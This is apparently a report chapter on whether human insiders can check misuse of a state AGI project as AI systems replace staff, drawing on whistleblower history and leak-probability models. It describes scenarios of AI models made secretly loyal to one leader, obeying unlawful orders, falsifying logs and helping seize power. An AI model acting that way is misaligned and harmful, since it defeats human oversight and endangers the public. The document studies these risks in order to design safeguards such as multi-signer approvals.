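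Truman might well have ignored the petition even if he had read it, since his senior scientific advisers had already endorsed using the bomb. The signatories could not force him to listen. Their laboratory had finished most of its contribution to the bomb, and the army had tested one successfully the day before the petition's date. A strike in Chicago would have hindered Groves very little. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that although Groves knew scientists were crucial, he also saw their work as one of many critical components. The people at Los Alamos had more leverage. Szilard sent a copy there, but Edward Teller, after talking to Oppenheimer, declined to circulate it.

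The Manhattan Project's secrecy was not perfect. The army's own history counted more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. But letting a detail slip to a friend does not check a leader's power, and the project's managers could tolerate many slips as long as scientists with doubts did not organise across laboratories.

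### Surveillance after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some of Americans' international communications without warrants and to collect records of their calls and emails in bulk. He had to renew the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

Congress later required five inspectors general to review the programme. One lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions that justified it, and nobody else in his office was allowed to know about the programme (Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, 2009), so his colleagues couldn't correct his mistakes. After he left in 2003, other lawyers gained access and found serious flaws in his work. Jack Goldsmith, the office's new head, decided to withdraw key opinions, according to Today in Civil Liberties History.

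In March 2004 the deputy attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify President Bush's surveillance programme while standing in for the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who was in hospital. Two of Bush's aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he refused too. Bush renewed the programme without either man's approval, and Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* names Mueller among the officials involved. A declassified account quoted in Federal Times' *Declassified* describes several senior officials as on "the brink of resignation".

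Bush backed down within days. He stopped the bulk collection of internet records, which the lawyers had found hardest to defend, but it resumed that July after a judge on the secret surveillance court approved it. Other parts of the programme continued without court approval until 2006 or 2007. The threat changed the legal basis of the surveillance more than its extent, but it was still an achievement to make a president submit part of a secret programme to a judge.

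The officials succeeded partly because Bush could sign the order himself, but the programme looked much weaker legally without the Justice Department's approval. If the department's leaders and the FBI's director had resigned together eight months before an election, the public would also have asked what they had objected to. The 45-day limit helped too, because it gave the lawyers regular opportunities to refuse.

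NSA staff who used the official channels fared much worse. In 2002 three former NSA officials, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, together with Diane Roark, who had worked for the House Intelligence Committee. They alleged that the agency had wasted large sums on a data-analysis system after rejecting a cheaper one with better privacy protections. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators evidence. He had also told the agency's lawyers that he thought the warrantless surveillance was illegal.

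The inspector general's report supported much of the complaint about waste. But in 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of all five while looking for the source of a New York Times story about the surveillance. None of them was the source. Drake had separately spoken to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste at the NSA, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. He faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a computer.

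Officials could fairly say that they prosecuted Drake over his contact with a reporter, not his evidence to an inspector general. That distinction matters legally, but it would hardly reassure an employee deciding whether to complain, because investigators looking for a leaker naturally start with people known to object. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had improperly revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department.

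Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee who gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, has said that Drake's treatment influenced him. He claimed that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials and that none had acted, and argued that the law did not properly protect contractors' staff. President Obama replied that Snowden could have used official channels, and pointed to an order he had signed to protect intelligence whistleblowers. The NSA published one email, in which Snowden asked its lawyers which laws and orders took precedence, and said it had found no report of abuse from him. Documents the agency released in 2016 showed more contact between Snowden and its oversight staff than it had first acknowledged, but no formal complaint about mass surveillance.

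Snowden's claim therefore remains unproven, although a worried conversation with a colleague might leave no written record. He was right about a weakness in the law, since Obama's order gave contractors' employees little protection against dismissal. His disclosures led Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015. But he released far more than the evidence of that programme, including details of foreign intelligence work, and he has lived in Russia since 2013.

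### What people do when someone asks them to do wrong

Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often people object, but a 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured it directly. They told 149 students in Amsterdam about an earlier study of sensory deprivation, in which participants had panicked and hallucinated. A researcher wanted to repeat it and asked the students to write to friends recommending that they take part, without mentioning the dangers. The researcher then left the students in a room with forms they could use to report the proposed study to an ethics committee, anonymously if they liked.

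About 77% of the students wrote the recommendation and reported nothing. Another 14% refused to write it, and 9% reported the study. Most of those who reported it also wrote the recommendation. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only about 4% predicted that they would obey, and nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report the study.

These students risked almost nothing by refusing, because the researcher had no power over their careers or freedom. Project staff would have much more to lose. But the students had only minutes to decide, and many people need longer to work out that something is wrong. The gap between prediction and behaviour is the most useful result here. The leaders and staff of an AGI project may all sincerely believe that staff would report misuse, but that belief isn't much of a safeguard.

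Surveys of federal employees are somewhat more encouraging. The Merit Systems Protection Board found that about 30% of employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity reported it in 1983, and about half did in 1992. The share of employees who had seen such activity in the past year fell from about 18% in 1992 to 11% in 2010. In both 1992 and 2010, roughly a third of those whose managers knew they had made a report said that someone had punished them or threatened to.

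These figures come from people describing their own conduct, and a report could mean just telling a supervisor. Much of what they had seen was waste, which is safer to report than a crime by the head of the agency. The most common reason people gave for keeping quiet was that they didn't expect anyone to act. If project staff think the same way, an inspector general who visibly follows up complaints may encourage more of them to report than another law against retaliation would.

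Intelligence staff who suffer retaliation have had little reason to expect that a complaint would succeed. Reviewers in the office of the intelligence community's inspector general examined 190 retaliation complaints from six agencies, made between 2010 and 2016. The agencies had decided only one in the employee's favour, and that took 742 days. The office didn't publish the review, but reporters obtained its findings in 2018. It is very hard to believe that only one complaint was justified, even though some of the others were surely unfounded and an agency may have settled a few without admitting anything.

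Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of dissent from this evidence. It leaves out people who kept silent and told nobody, so it probably makes insiders look braver than they are. It also leaves out quiet successes, such as an official who privately talks a superior out of an order. Some cases became public only years later. The New York Times reported the 2004 hospital visit in January 2006, nearly two years after it happened, and Comey gave the Senate a detailed first-hand account in May 2007. Rotblat didn't publish a full account until 1985. He had hidden his real reason for leaving, and other scientists may have done the same. Some scientists never joined, including Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission and refused an invitation to work on the bomb.

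### Leaving, or staying to object

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*) and called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

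Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views, and that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Leaving before then made it hard to accuse him of seeking money. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, though company executives' calls for a slowdown also contributed to it.

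David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned a few weeks later. He argued that the company relied on trial and error and should instead copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep a single mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson did not blame his former colleagues and called them smart and hard-working in his essay (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). Both men were worried about companies losing control of AI rather than leaders misusing it.

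On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026) acknowledged that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own part of it safe. His argument is serious because people who stay in order to object can go for years without objecting, while still doing useful work for the company.

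But someone has to be inside to notice the next problem. In 2024 Lawfare described OpenAI as arguably the best place for anyone hoping to sound the alarm about a dangerous system. That year, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff left within months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee (Fortune, 2024). He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. The departures warned the public but left fewer people to resist that influence.

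Some of the most effective statements in September 2026 came from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Outsiders could have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy employee, but people still running research teams at the company were much harder to dismiss. Nolan notes that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training, but by the end of August OpenAI was training a more powerful model.

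Staff who stay can also influence decisions directly. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model that had failed safety tests. The decision depended on employees running those tests and reporting the results honestly, but it also depended on leaders who had asked for the tests and were willing to act on them. A director who wanted a model to be personally loyal would not commission a test for that loyalty.

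Leaving would achieve much less in a secret project than in a company. Coxon could explain his reasons publicly, but a departing engineer with a security clearance would be closer to Rotblat's position and might not be able to explain theirs even to colleagues in the next compartment. It would usually be better to report the problem first and resign only if that failed. Joe Benton took a different route when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). An engineer on a state project could similarly join the technical staff of a congressional committee and still use what they knew.

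### What made insiders effective

| Case | Rank | Numbers | Knowledge of the whole | Hard to replace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Scientist | One | Knew the purpose | No | Project continued, and colleagues did not learn his reason |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | Laboratory scientists | 70 | Knew the purpose, but not the military plans | No, their main work was over | Truman never saw it |
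| Justice Department and FBI, 2004 | Heads or deputies | Several | Yes, once more lawyers had access | Yes | Bush changed part of the programme |
| Drake and his colleagues, from 2002 | Senior NSA staff and a congressional aide | Five | Much of it | No | Report backed them on waste, but the FBI investigated them |
| Snowden, 2013 | Contractor's employee | One | Unusually wide access | No | Congress changed the law after an illegal disclosure |
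| Coxon and Robinson, 2026 | Company staff | Two, separately | Knew their companies' approach to safety | Probably not | Public attention |

The officials of 2004 are the only people in the table who had all four advantages and the only ones who changed a secret programme from inside without an outcry from outside. Six famous cases can't show how much each advantage contributed. Rank probably helped mostly by making people hard to replace, since the law gave Comey a decision that Bush could not easily hand to someone else. South Korea's officers in 2024 were also hard to replace for a few hours, because Yoon had no time to find replacements.

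Collective refusal is more effective when those refusing make up a large share of the people who can do the work. The 70 petitioners were a tiny fraction of the project, while the handful of officials in 2004 made up much of the leadership of the Justice Department and the FBI. People are also more willing to refuse when others do. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants went on to give what they thought were the most powerful electric shocks, but only 4 of 40 did when two other apparent participants refused first. The 21 staff who resigned from the Department of Government Efficiency in February 2025 also acted together, but they lost their leverage by resigning at the same time as they announced their objection. Comey and his colleagues still had leverage because they had not yet left.

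Knowing about the whole programme lets an insider turn unease into an objection that other people can check. Snowden had this knowledge because he administered computer systems that crossed compartments, but he had no rank or allies and could not make the agency change course, so he went to the press. The employee who reported Trump's call with Ukraine's president in 2019 also lacked rank, but found an inspector general willing to press the matter.

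A leader who studied these cases could take precautions against each one. The most senior officials are the easiest to choose for loyalty, but Bush had appointed Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller himself and they still resisted him. Such a leader would be safer letting very few people see the whole project, as Groves did, and making sure that somebody else could always do their work.

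## What remains of these checks when AI systems do most of the work?

The Manhattan Project needed so many people that General Groves could only partly control what his workers knew and how easily he could replace them. If AI systems did most of the research, engineering and administration, a project's leader could let very few people see the whole project and could do without nearly all of them.

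Forethought builds much of its report on coups around the possibility that developers will train AI systems to do the work for which leaders now need many people, and to obey one person. Once those systems can run an institution, its leader can ignore refusals, and staff who leave no longer see what happens next. In one of the report's scenarios, the US government launches "Project Prometheus" in 2030 to build superintelligence and puts Nathan Reeves in charge. He gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. With no research team left to object, he then orders those systems to make every future model secretly loyal to him.

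Human helpers also limit what a leader can openly ask for. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that leaders who want more power need justifications their supporters can rally behind. A leader would not need to persuade AI systems that simply follow instructions.

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a short book on democracy and AI, lists about thirty "implicit guardrails" that exist only because people do the work. For example, staff can quit, refuse an order or warn a reporter. Fisher argues that lawmakers wrote existing laws while these restraints were in place, so the laws may stop working when the restraints disappear, as whistleblower statutes would in an office with no staff.

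The argument holds only if AI systems can do the work and will do it even when the order is unlawful. Forethought expects a lot of pressure to make government systems follow the law, but worries that leaders will resist it and that a crisis would reduce scrutiny. Whether the systems will carry out unlawful orders is therefore still open, but AI companies are already close to having systems that can do some kinds of work.

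### How far automation has gone

Google's chief executive announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic's stock-market filing shows that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration from AI "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

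Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, shows what one engineer can now supervise. Translating Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust took 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and got through 535,496 lines in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of each change. The result did not compile at first, so Claude spent roughly another 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used an unreleased model for much of the work. Translation is also easier to automate than invention, because engineers can test the new program against the old one.

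People still decide what a project is for, and engineers at Google still approve the code. People may also be better than AI systems at judging which research is worth doing, although this is hard to measure because experts disagree. Anthropic's TASTE test measures this judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the test's preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. A state AGI project that started today would still need researchers, but probably far fewer than its output would suggest.

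### Fewer witnesses

Suppose n people could report some misuse, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. They all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table shows how quickly that chance falls as the staff shrinks.

| People who could report | Chance of a report if each has a 1% chance | Chance of a report if fear affects everyone together | Chance each person needs for a 90% chance of a report |
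|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 37% |

A report of wrongdoing can be almost certain in a project with 500 people, even if nearly all of them are timid. In a project with five, each person would need a better than one in three chance of reporting for the chance of at least one report to reach 90%.

The third column drops the assumption that people decide independently whether to report. In its scenario, staff in half of all projects are too frightened to report anything, and each person in the other half has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from 500 people drops from 99% to 50%, because adding people to a frightened project doesn't make a report more likely. The figure for five people barely changes. A large staff is therefore a weaker safeguard than the simple formula implies, so replacing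 staff with AI systems removes somewhat less protection.

People's decisions are likely to be linked, because they work for the same director, hear the same legal advice and watch what happens to the first person who complains. They also influence one another. Davidson describes a tactic from Naunihal Singh's research on military coups: the plotters gather senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait. Nobody objects, so each officer concludes that the others support the coup. A project director could do much the same at a staff meeting. In a short story in Fisher's book, an AI company announces at a staff meeting that it will supply the government with superintelligence, and nobody asks a question.

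A report can also encourage others to come forward, which strengthens the evidence but doesn't help produce the first report. Some people may stay silent because they assume a colleague has already reported the problem.

p is the product of three probabilities, namely that a person sees the misuse, that they understand what they see, and that they report it once they understand it. In a compartmentalised project of 500 people, these might be 20%, 50% and 10%, making p 1%. Automation would change each probability differently. The five people who remained might have much wider access than an ordinary engineer has now, which could make them more likely to see misuse. But they would understand less of what they saw if AI systems wrote the training examples, ran the training and summarised the results for them.

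Sumner would have had to read almost 49,000 lines a day to read all of the old program in 11 days. Supervisors of such work have to rely on tests and AI reviewers, which can show that a program does what it should but not what else it does. This is especially dangerous with hidden loyalties, because a secretly loyal model reviewing work on its successor would have no reason to flag the same loyalty in the new model.

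Having fewer engineers would make a report less likely, even if each of them saw and understood everything. In the Amsterdam experiment on obedience, the students knew exactly what was wrong with the proposed study, and 9% reported it. If engineers reported at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be 99% with fifty engineers and 38% with five. The students risked much less than an engineer would, so the true figures could well be lower.

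### How quickly do secrets leak?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used real cases to estimate how likely people are to expose a secret, to try to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing could not stay hidden. In the model, each of N people has a probability p of leaking in any year. The expected number of leaks per year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt).

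Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The three were the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from black men with syphilis.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
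|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, and 125 people could keep one for a century at the same risk. Even at the highest rate, the chance of exposure within five years would be 44% for a group of 500, 6% for 50 and 0.6% for five. By this measure, the 1% in the earlier calculation overstated how likely staff are to expose a secret.

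The estimates are very rough, however. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make p too high. Grimes also counted whole institutions, although most NSA staff probably knew nothing about the programme, and Hagen objects that this would make p too low for the people who did know. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known, the same method would give a rate a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledged both problems and deliberately chose large headcounts to be generous to the people keeping the secret. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the model can't predict how long an AGI project would keep a secret. Its more modest conclusion, that secrets probably last mainly because few people know them and not because those people are unusually discreet, still seems right.

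The philosopher M R. X. Dentith, whose critique Hagen discusses, points out that none of the people who exposed these three secrets was one of the conspirators. Snowden, the health official Peter Buxtun and the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst just worked close enough to the wrongdoing to discover it. This matters for an automated project because its leader's closest helpers may be the last to lose their jobs, while the first could be administrators, analysts and junior engineers who might have discovered wrongdoing by accident.

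Grimes also assumed that a single leak ends a secret. Hagen replies that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and Drake and Binney also spoke out, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. An engineer who reported a loyal model without proof might have just as little effect. Hagen adds that a conspiracy can succeed with temporary secrecy, and a leader who used AI to seize power might need only a few weeks of it.

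The original paper contained a mistake about groups that change size. Some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling as people who knew the secret died, but an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again, as the magazine Little Atoms objected. Grimes fixed the formula in a *Correction* (2016), which left the results for groups of constant size unchanged. The corrected formula suits a shrinking project better. If a director dismisses 495 of 500 staff, those people can still report what they saw before they left, but not what happens afterwards.

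Mass dismissals could also backfire. Grimes thought that removing people quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest and make leaks more likely. In Fisher's story, the companies consider letting their researchers go but worry about whistleblowers and a public backlash. They keep the researchers but compartmentalise them, until only a handful review the most important work. When the government demands a model without ethical limits, the few people with the necessary access remove the limits, and nobody else at the company hears about it. This path seems more likely than mass dismissal, so a project with a large staff may still have few witnesses.

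### Less leverage

Refusal works differently, because one person's refusal is rarely enough to stop a task. Suppose a project has 500 staff, any of whom can do any job, and a task needs 400 of them. If 101 refuse, only 399 are left and the task stops. If AI systems take over most of the work and the task needs only five people, 496 have to refuse to stop it, so the share of staff who must refuse rises from about 20% to more than 99%.

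Whether refusals stop a task depends on how many spare people the director has, not on how many work on the project. If the project employed only five people and needed all of them, a single refusal would stop the task. In the Amsterdam experiment, 14% of the students refused to write the recommendation. At that rate, about 70 of the 500 staff would refuse, too few to stop a task that needs 400, but there would be a 53% chance that at least one of the five refused. A partly automated project could therefore be easier to stop than a large one for a while, if its last few experts had no substitutes.

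That period may be short, and a careful director could avoid it by keeping a few spare engineers. Former staff would also make good replacements, since they already know the work and may need a job. Once AI systems can do what the last five people do, refusals will no longer stop the task. The director also wouldn't need time to find replacements, time that President Yoon didn't have in South Korea.

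Automation would also remove quieter resistance, such as the half-hearted obedience of South Korea's soldiers and police. Fisher observes that large organisations lose much of their power because employees have their own goals, and that an automated organisation may not have this problem. Reluctant staff slow down many bad orders that nobody is brave enough to refuse, whereas an AI system with no objection to an order would carry it out at full speed.

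### Who stays, and who watches them

Automation would let a leader choose staff much more carefully. People differ in how likely they are to report, which changes the earlier calculation. Suppose 490 of the 500 staff would never report anything and each of the other ten has a 50% chance of doing so. The average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one report is 99.9%. But if the director identifies those ten and moves them elsewhere, that chance drops to zero, and the project loses only 2% of its staff.

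Leaders who prefer loyal staff have usually had to accept less competent ones. Fisher argues that the most capable people often refuse to serve a tyrant, who then has to rely on less able followers and becomes less effective. If AI systems did the difficult work, those followers would no longer need to be capable. A director could fill the last five posts with friends who couldn't have trained a model. They would be less able to recognise wrongdoing and less willing to report it.

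This has limits, since President Bush had appointed several of the officials who resisted him in 2004. But he needed lawyers whom the rest of the government would take seriously, and he could not read all their messages.

Fisher points out that governments have been able to record communications for decades but never had enough people to analyse them all. An AI system could read every message and document on a project's network for its leaders. They could install it to catch spies, which is why Harris and Harris want continuous monitoring. A small change to its instructions would then be enough to make it look for potential whistleblowers.

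Monitoring reduces the chance of a report proportionally more when the staff is small. If it halved each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.5%, a project with 500 potential witnesses would still have a 92% chance of at least one report. With five witnesses, the chance would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The larger danger is that monitoring would identify the ten people out of 500 who might speak up. An engineer unaware of the monitoring might also reveal their doubts by asking the project's AI assistant whether an order was legal.

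### Work that outruns the deadlines

An automated project could progress much faster than officials handle complaints. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson that, once AI systems fully automate AI research, there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months. At that pace, the three weeks that US law allows for an urgent concern to reach Congress would equal about six months of progress at today's speed. If the pace continued, the eight months that officials delayed the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard would equal six years.

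The estimate is speculative, and shortages of computing power could slow progress. But the problem can arise even at a less dramatic pace. Claude translated most of Bun in two days, while an inspector general has two weeks just to decide whether a complaint is credible. By the time the inspector general decided, the project could have already replaced the model in the complaint, after using it to help build the next one.

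Speed also leaves staff less time to decide whether to report. Rotblat had months to think about leaving Los Alamos, and Comey knew when the surveillance programme was due for renewal. An engineer whose AI systems finished a training run overnight might not learn of a problem until the model was in use. Fisher makes a similar point about elections: if AI made society change ten times as fast, one presidential term would bring as much change as forty years do now. Voters and courts would still have their usual remedies, but much more would have changed by the time they could use them.

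### What leaders would still need people for

Automation would plausibly leave more of the check in place than these calculations suggest, because AI systems leave written records of work that people might have arranged in conversation. If a director tells an engineer to make a model loyal, the only evidence may be their memories. If the director tells an AI system, it will probably leave a record of the instruction, the training examples and each change. One person who copied those records could provide stronger evidence than fifty witnesses who had only heard rumours. This partly answers Hagen's point that leaks often fail for lack of evidence.

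Logs could be the most valuable replacement for lost witnesses, but they help only if someone independent can read them. The director might control the logs, or order an AI system to delete or falsify them, and no human would have to carry out that order. A large project also produces far more text than five people can read. They could ask another AI system to search it for misuse, which might work very well as long as that system wasn't loyal to the director too.

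The remaining staff would also hold powerful positions. Someone has to approve a model's release, control access to its weights and sign for its use. These people would see much more than a junior engineer does, and legislators would find their reports hard to dismiss. The officials who resisted Bush in 2004 held such positions, but they had leverage partly because the programme relied on the attorney general's approval. If a director could give the final approval alone, the project's most senior engineer might have no such leverage.

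The strongest part of the contrary case is that governments still need people for physical work. AI systems run in data centres that people build, power and repair, on chips that people manufacture. Most troops and police are still human, and they can refuse to arrest legislators whatever a model advises. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it eventually gave up power, because it could not run the country without the public's cooperation. AI models can't run a country without its people's cooperation either, at least until robots or other machines can do much more of the physical work.

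This is a better safeguard against someone holding power than against someone seizing it. Forethought lists successful coups that needed very few soldiers: 150 in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because other forces did not intervene. Davidson argues that automated forces would have the same weakness. If 10% of them were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that could be enough. Soldiers are not needed for many kinds of misuse, such as spying on opponents or planning an election campaign with a model that nobody else can use.

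People who do physical work would also rarely know what they were supporting. An electrician at a data centre could cut the power to a training run but would not know that the model was learning to obey one official. The few engineers who did know might have no way to stop the run. In a project staffed by people, the same person can often notice misuse and withhold something the leader needs. Automation could split these abilities between different people, and the check would then work only if those who knew about the misuse could reach those able to stop it.

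### Which protection weakens first?

The right to refuse would probably weaken as a check first for engineers. It would still protect them from punishment, but as soon as AI systems could replace them, the project would no longer depend on their consent. This could happen while hundreds of people still worked there. The right would remain a check for longer among soldiers, data centre staff and officials whose approval the law requires, because a leader would still need their cooperation.

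An oath to the constitution would lose some of its force more gradually. Part of its value comes from colleagues having heard one another swear it, and a team of five loyalists would offer little of that support. But the oath could still matter to each person who remained, perhaps more than before, since one conscientious official with full access could do more than a junior engineer in a team of hundreds. However, leaders would choose those officials, and could choose people who swore the oath without meaning it.

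Protected disclosure should last longest, because it needs only one person with evidence and someone independent to receive it. It could survive the loss of all the engineers if an auditor or a legislator's technical adviser could still see the logs. But it would be much less valuable by then, since five potential witnesses are much less likely to produce a report than 500. It would end when everyone who could see what the AI systems were doing owed their position to the leader.

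## What could keep human staff able to check an automated project?

A leader who no longer needs many people has little reason to keep them, so Congress would have to create human roles deliberately. Nuclear weapons control is a precedent, because governments have kept people in that process even where machines could be faster.

### Decisions that need several people

The U.S. Air Force's two-person concept for nuclear weapons is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. An older Department of Energy order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task and to be in a position to detect an unauthorised act.

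These rules guard against a rogue operator, but not against an unlawful order from the president, who alone can authorise a nuclear strike. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen after such an order. A command centre checks the president's identity and can send a coded message to the launch crews within a minute. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, even if the other six officers refuse. The crews sit in underground bunkers and don't know why the president gave the order, so they have no basis for judging whether it is lawful.

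An AGI project that copied this system would stop a lone saboteur but not its own director. To check the director, it would have to require every signature, with no spare signers. At the refusal rate in the Amsterdam experiment, five people whose signatures are all required have a 53% chance of stopping a task. If any three of the five signatures were enough to release a model, three people would have to refuse to block it, and the chance would fall to about 2%.

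Senior officers are better placed than the crews to question a president's order, because they would hear it first. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the president wanted to use nuclear weapons, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) puts more weight on obedience, describing military leaders as required to transmit and implement the president's decision. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state, though they had no legal obligation to do so.

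In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), Betts and Waxman proposed giving this kind of check a legal basis. Except during an enemy attack, the defence secretary would certify that a launch order was valid, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Knight-Boyle replies that officials would have to argue about whether the exception applied, that the delay could undermine deterrence, and that unelected officials would in practice have a veto.

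The objection about speed is much weaker for an AGI project. A president may have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but a large training run can usually wait a day, and it is hard to think of an attack that would require changing whom a model obeys. Congress could therefore rule out any emergency exception for changing whom a model obeys. The objection about a veto also applies to the right to refuse, and a similar limit would help. Signers could refuse only on legal grounds or because of failed tests.

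The bigger weakness of Betts and Waxman's scheme is that the president appoints both officials. The Arms Control Association describes a proposal that would instead require the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree to a nuclear launch. Courts would probably not let a legislator approve an executive decision in an AGI project, but a federal judge might be able to, since judges already approve surveillance warrants. The association calls a role for the Supreme Court in nuclear launches one of the more ludicrous ideas. That criticism is fair when missiles are in the air, but a judge would have days to consider a training run.

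Congress could require named people to sign off on a few decisions: starting a very large training run, changing whom a model obeys, releasing a model, and letting anyone use one without safeguards. Each signer would hold a cryptographic key, and the computers would not proceed without all the keys. One ill or bribed signer could then hold up the project, so each would need a deputy. To make it harder for a director to replace a reluctant signer with a friend, the law could delay a new signer's authority for 30 days and require the project to tell Congress about the change immediately.

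### Separate teams and a minimum staff

A project could also give separate teams control of the training data, the training run, the tests and the release. A director who wanted a model loyal to them personally would have to deceive or win over all four teams. But dividing the work could make misuse harder to notice, so the teams should share information.

The testers need the most information. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors who had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Giving testers this access makes theft more likely, although they could work on secured machines inside the building. Each handover between teams might add a day's delay. A director could undo the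 separation by merging the teams, or more quietly by having one AI system do the work of all four teams. The testers should therefore use a different model from the one that wrote the training data.

Separate teams need enough staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how countries could check one another's AI projects, says that some people could remain even if AI systems can do all the engineering, especially if the rules require significant human oversight. A statutory minimum number of staff would be cheap for a project that spends billions on computers. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year.

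Keeping those people useful is harder. Engineers who only approve an AI system's work will gradually lose their skills, and a director could fill the posts with loyalists who never had any. To count toward the minimum, staff should have to pass a practical test, such as finding a fault that outsiders have planted in a set of training data. A director might also leave posts empty, but the law could discourage this by suspending all reserved decisions whenever staff numbers fell below the minimum.

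### Logs that staff can read

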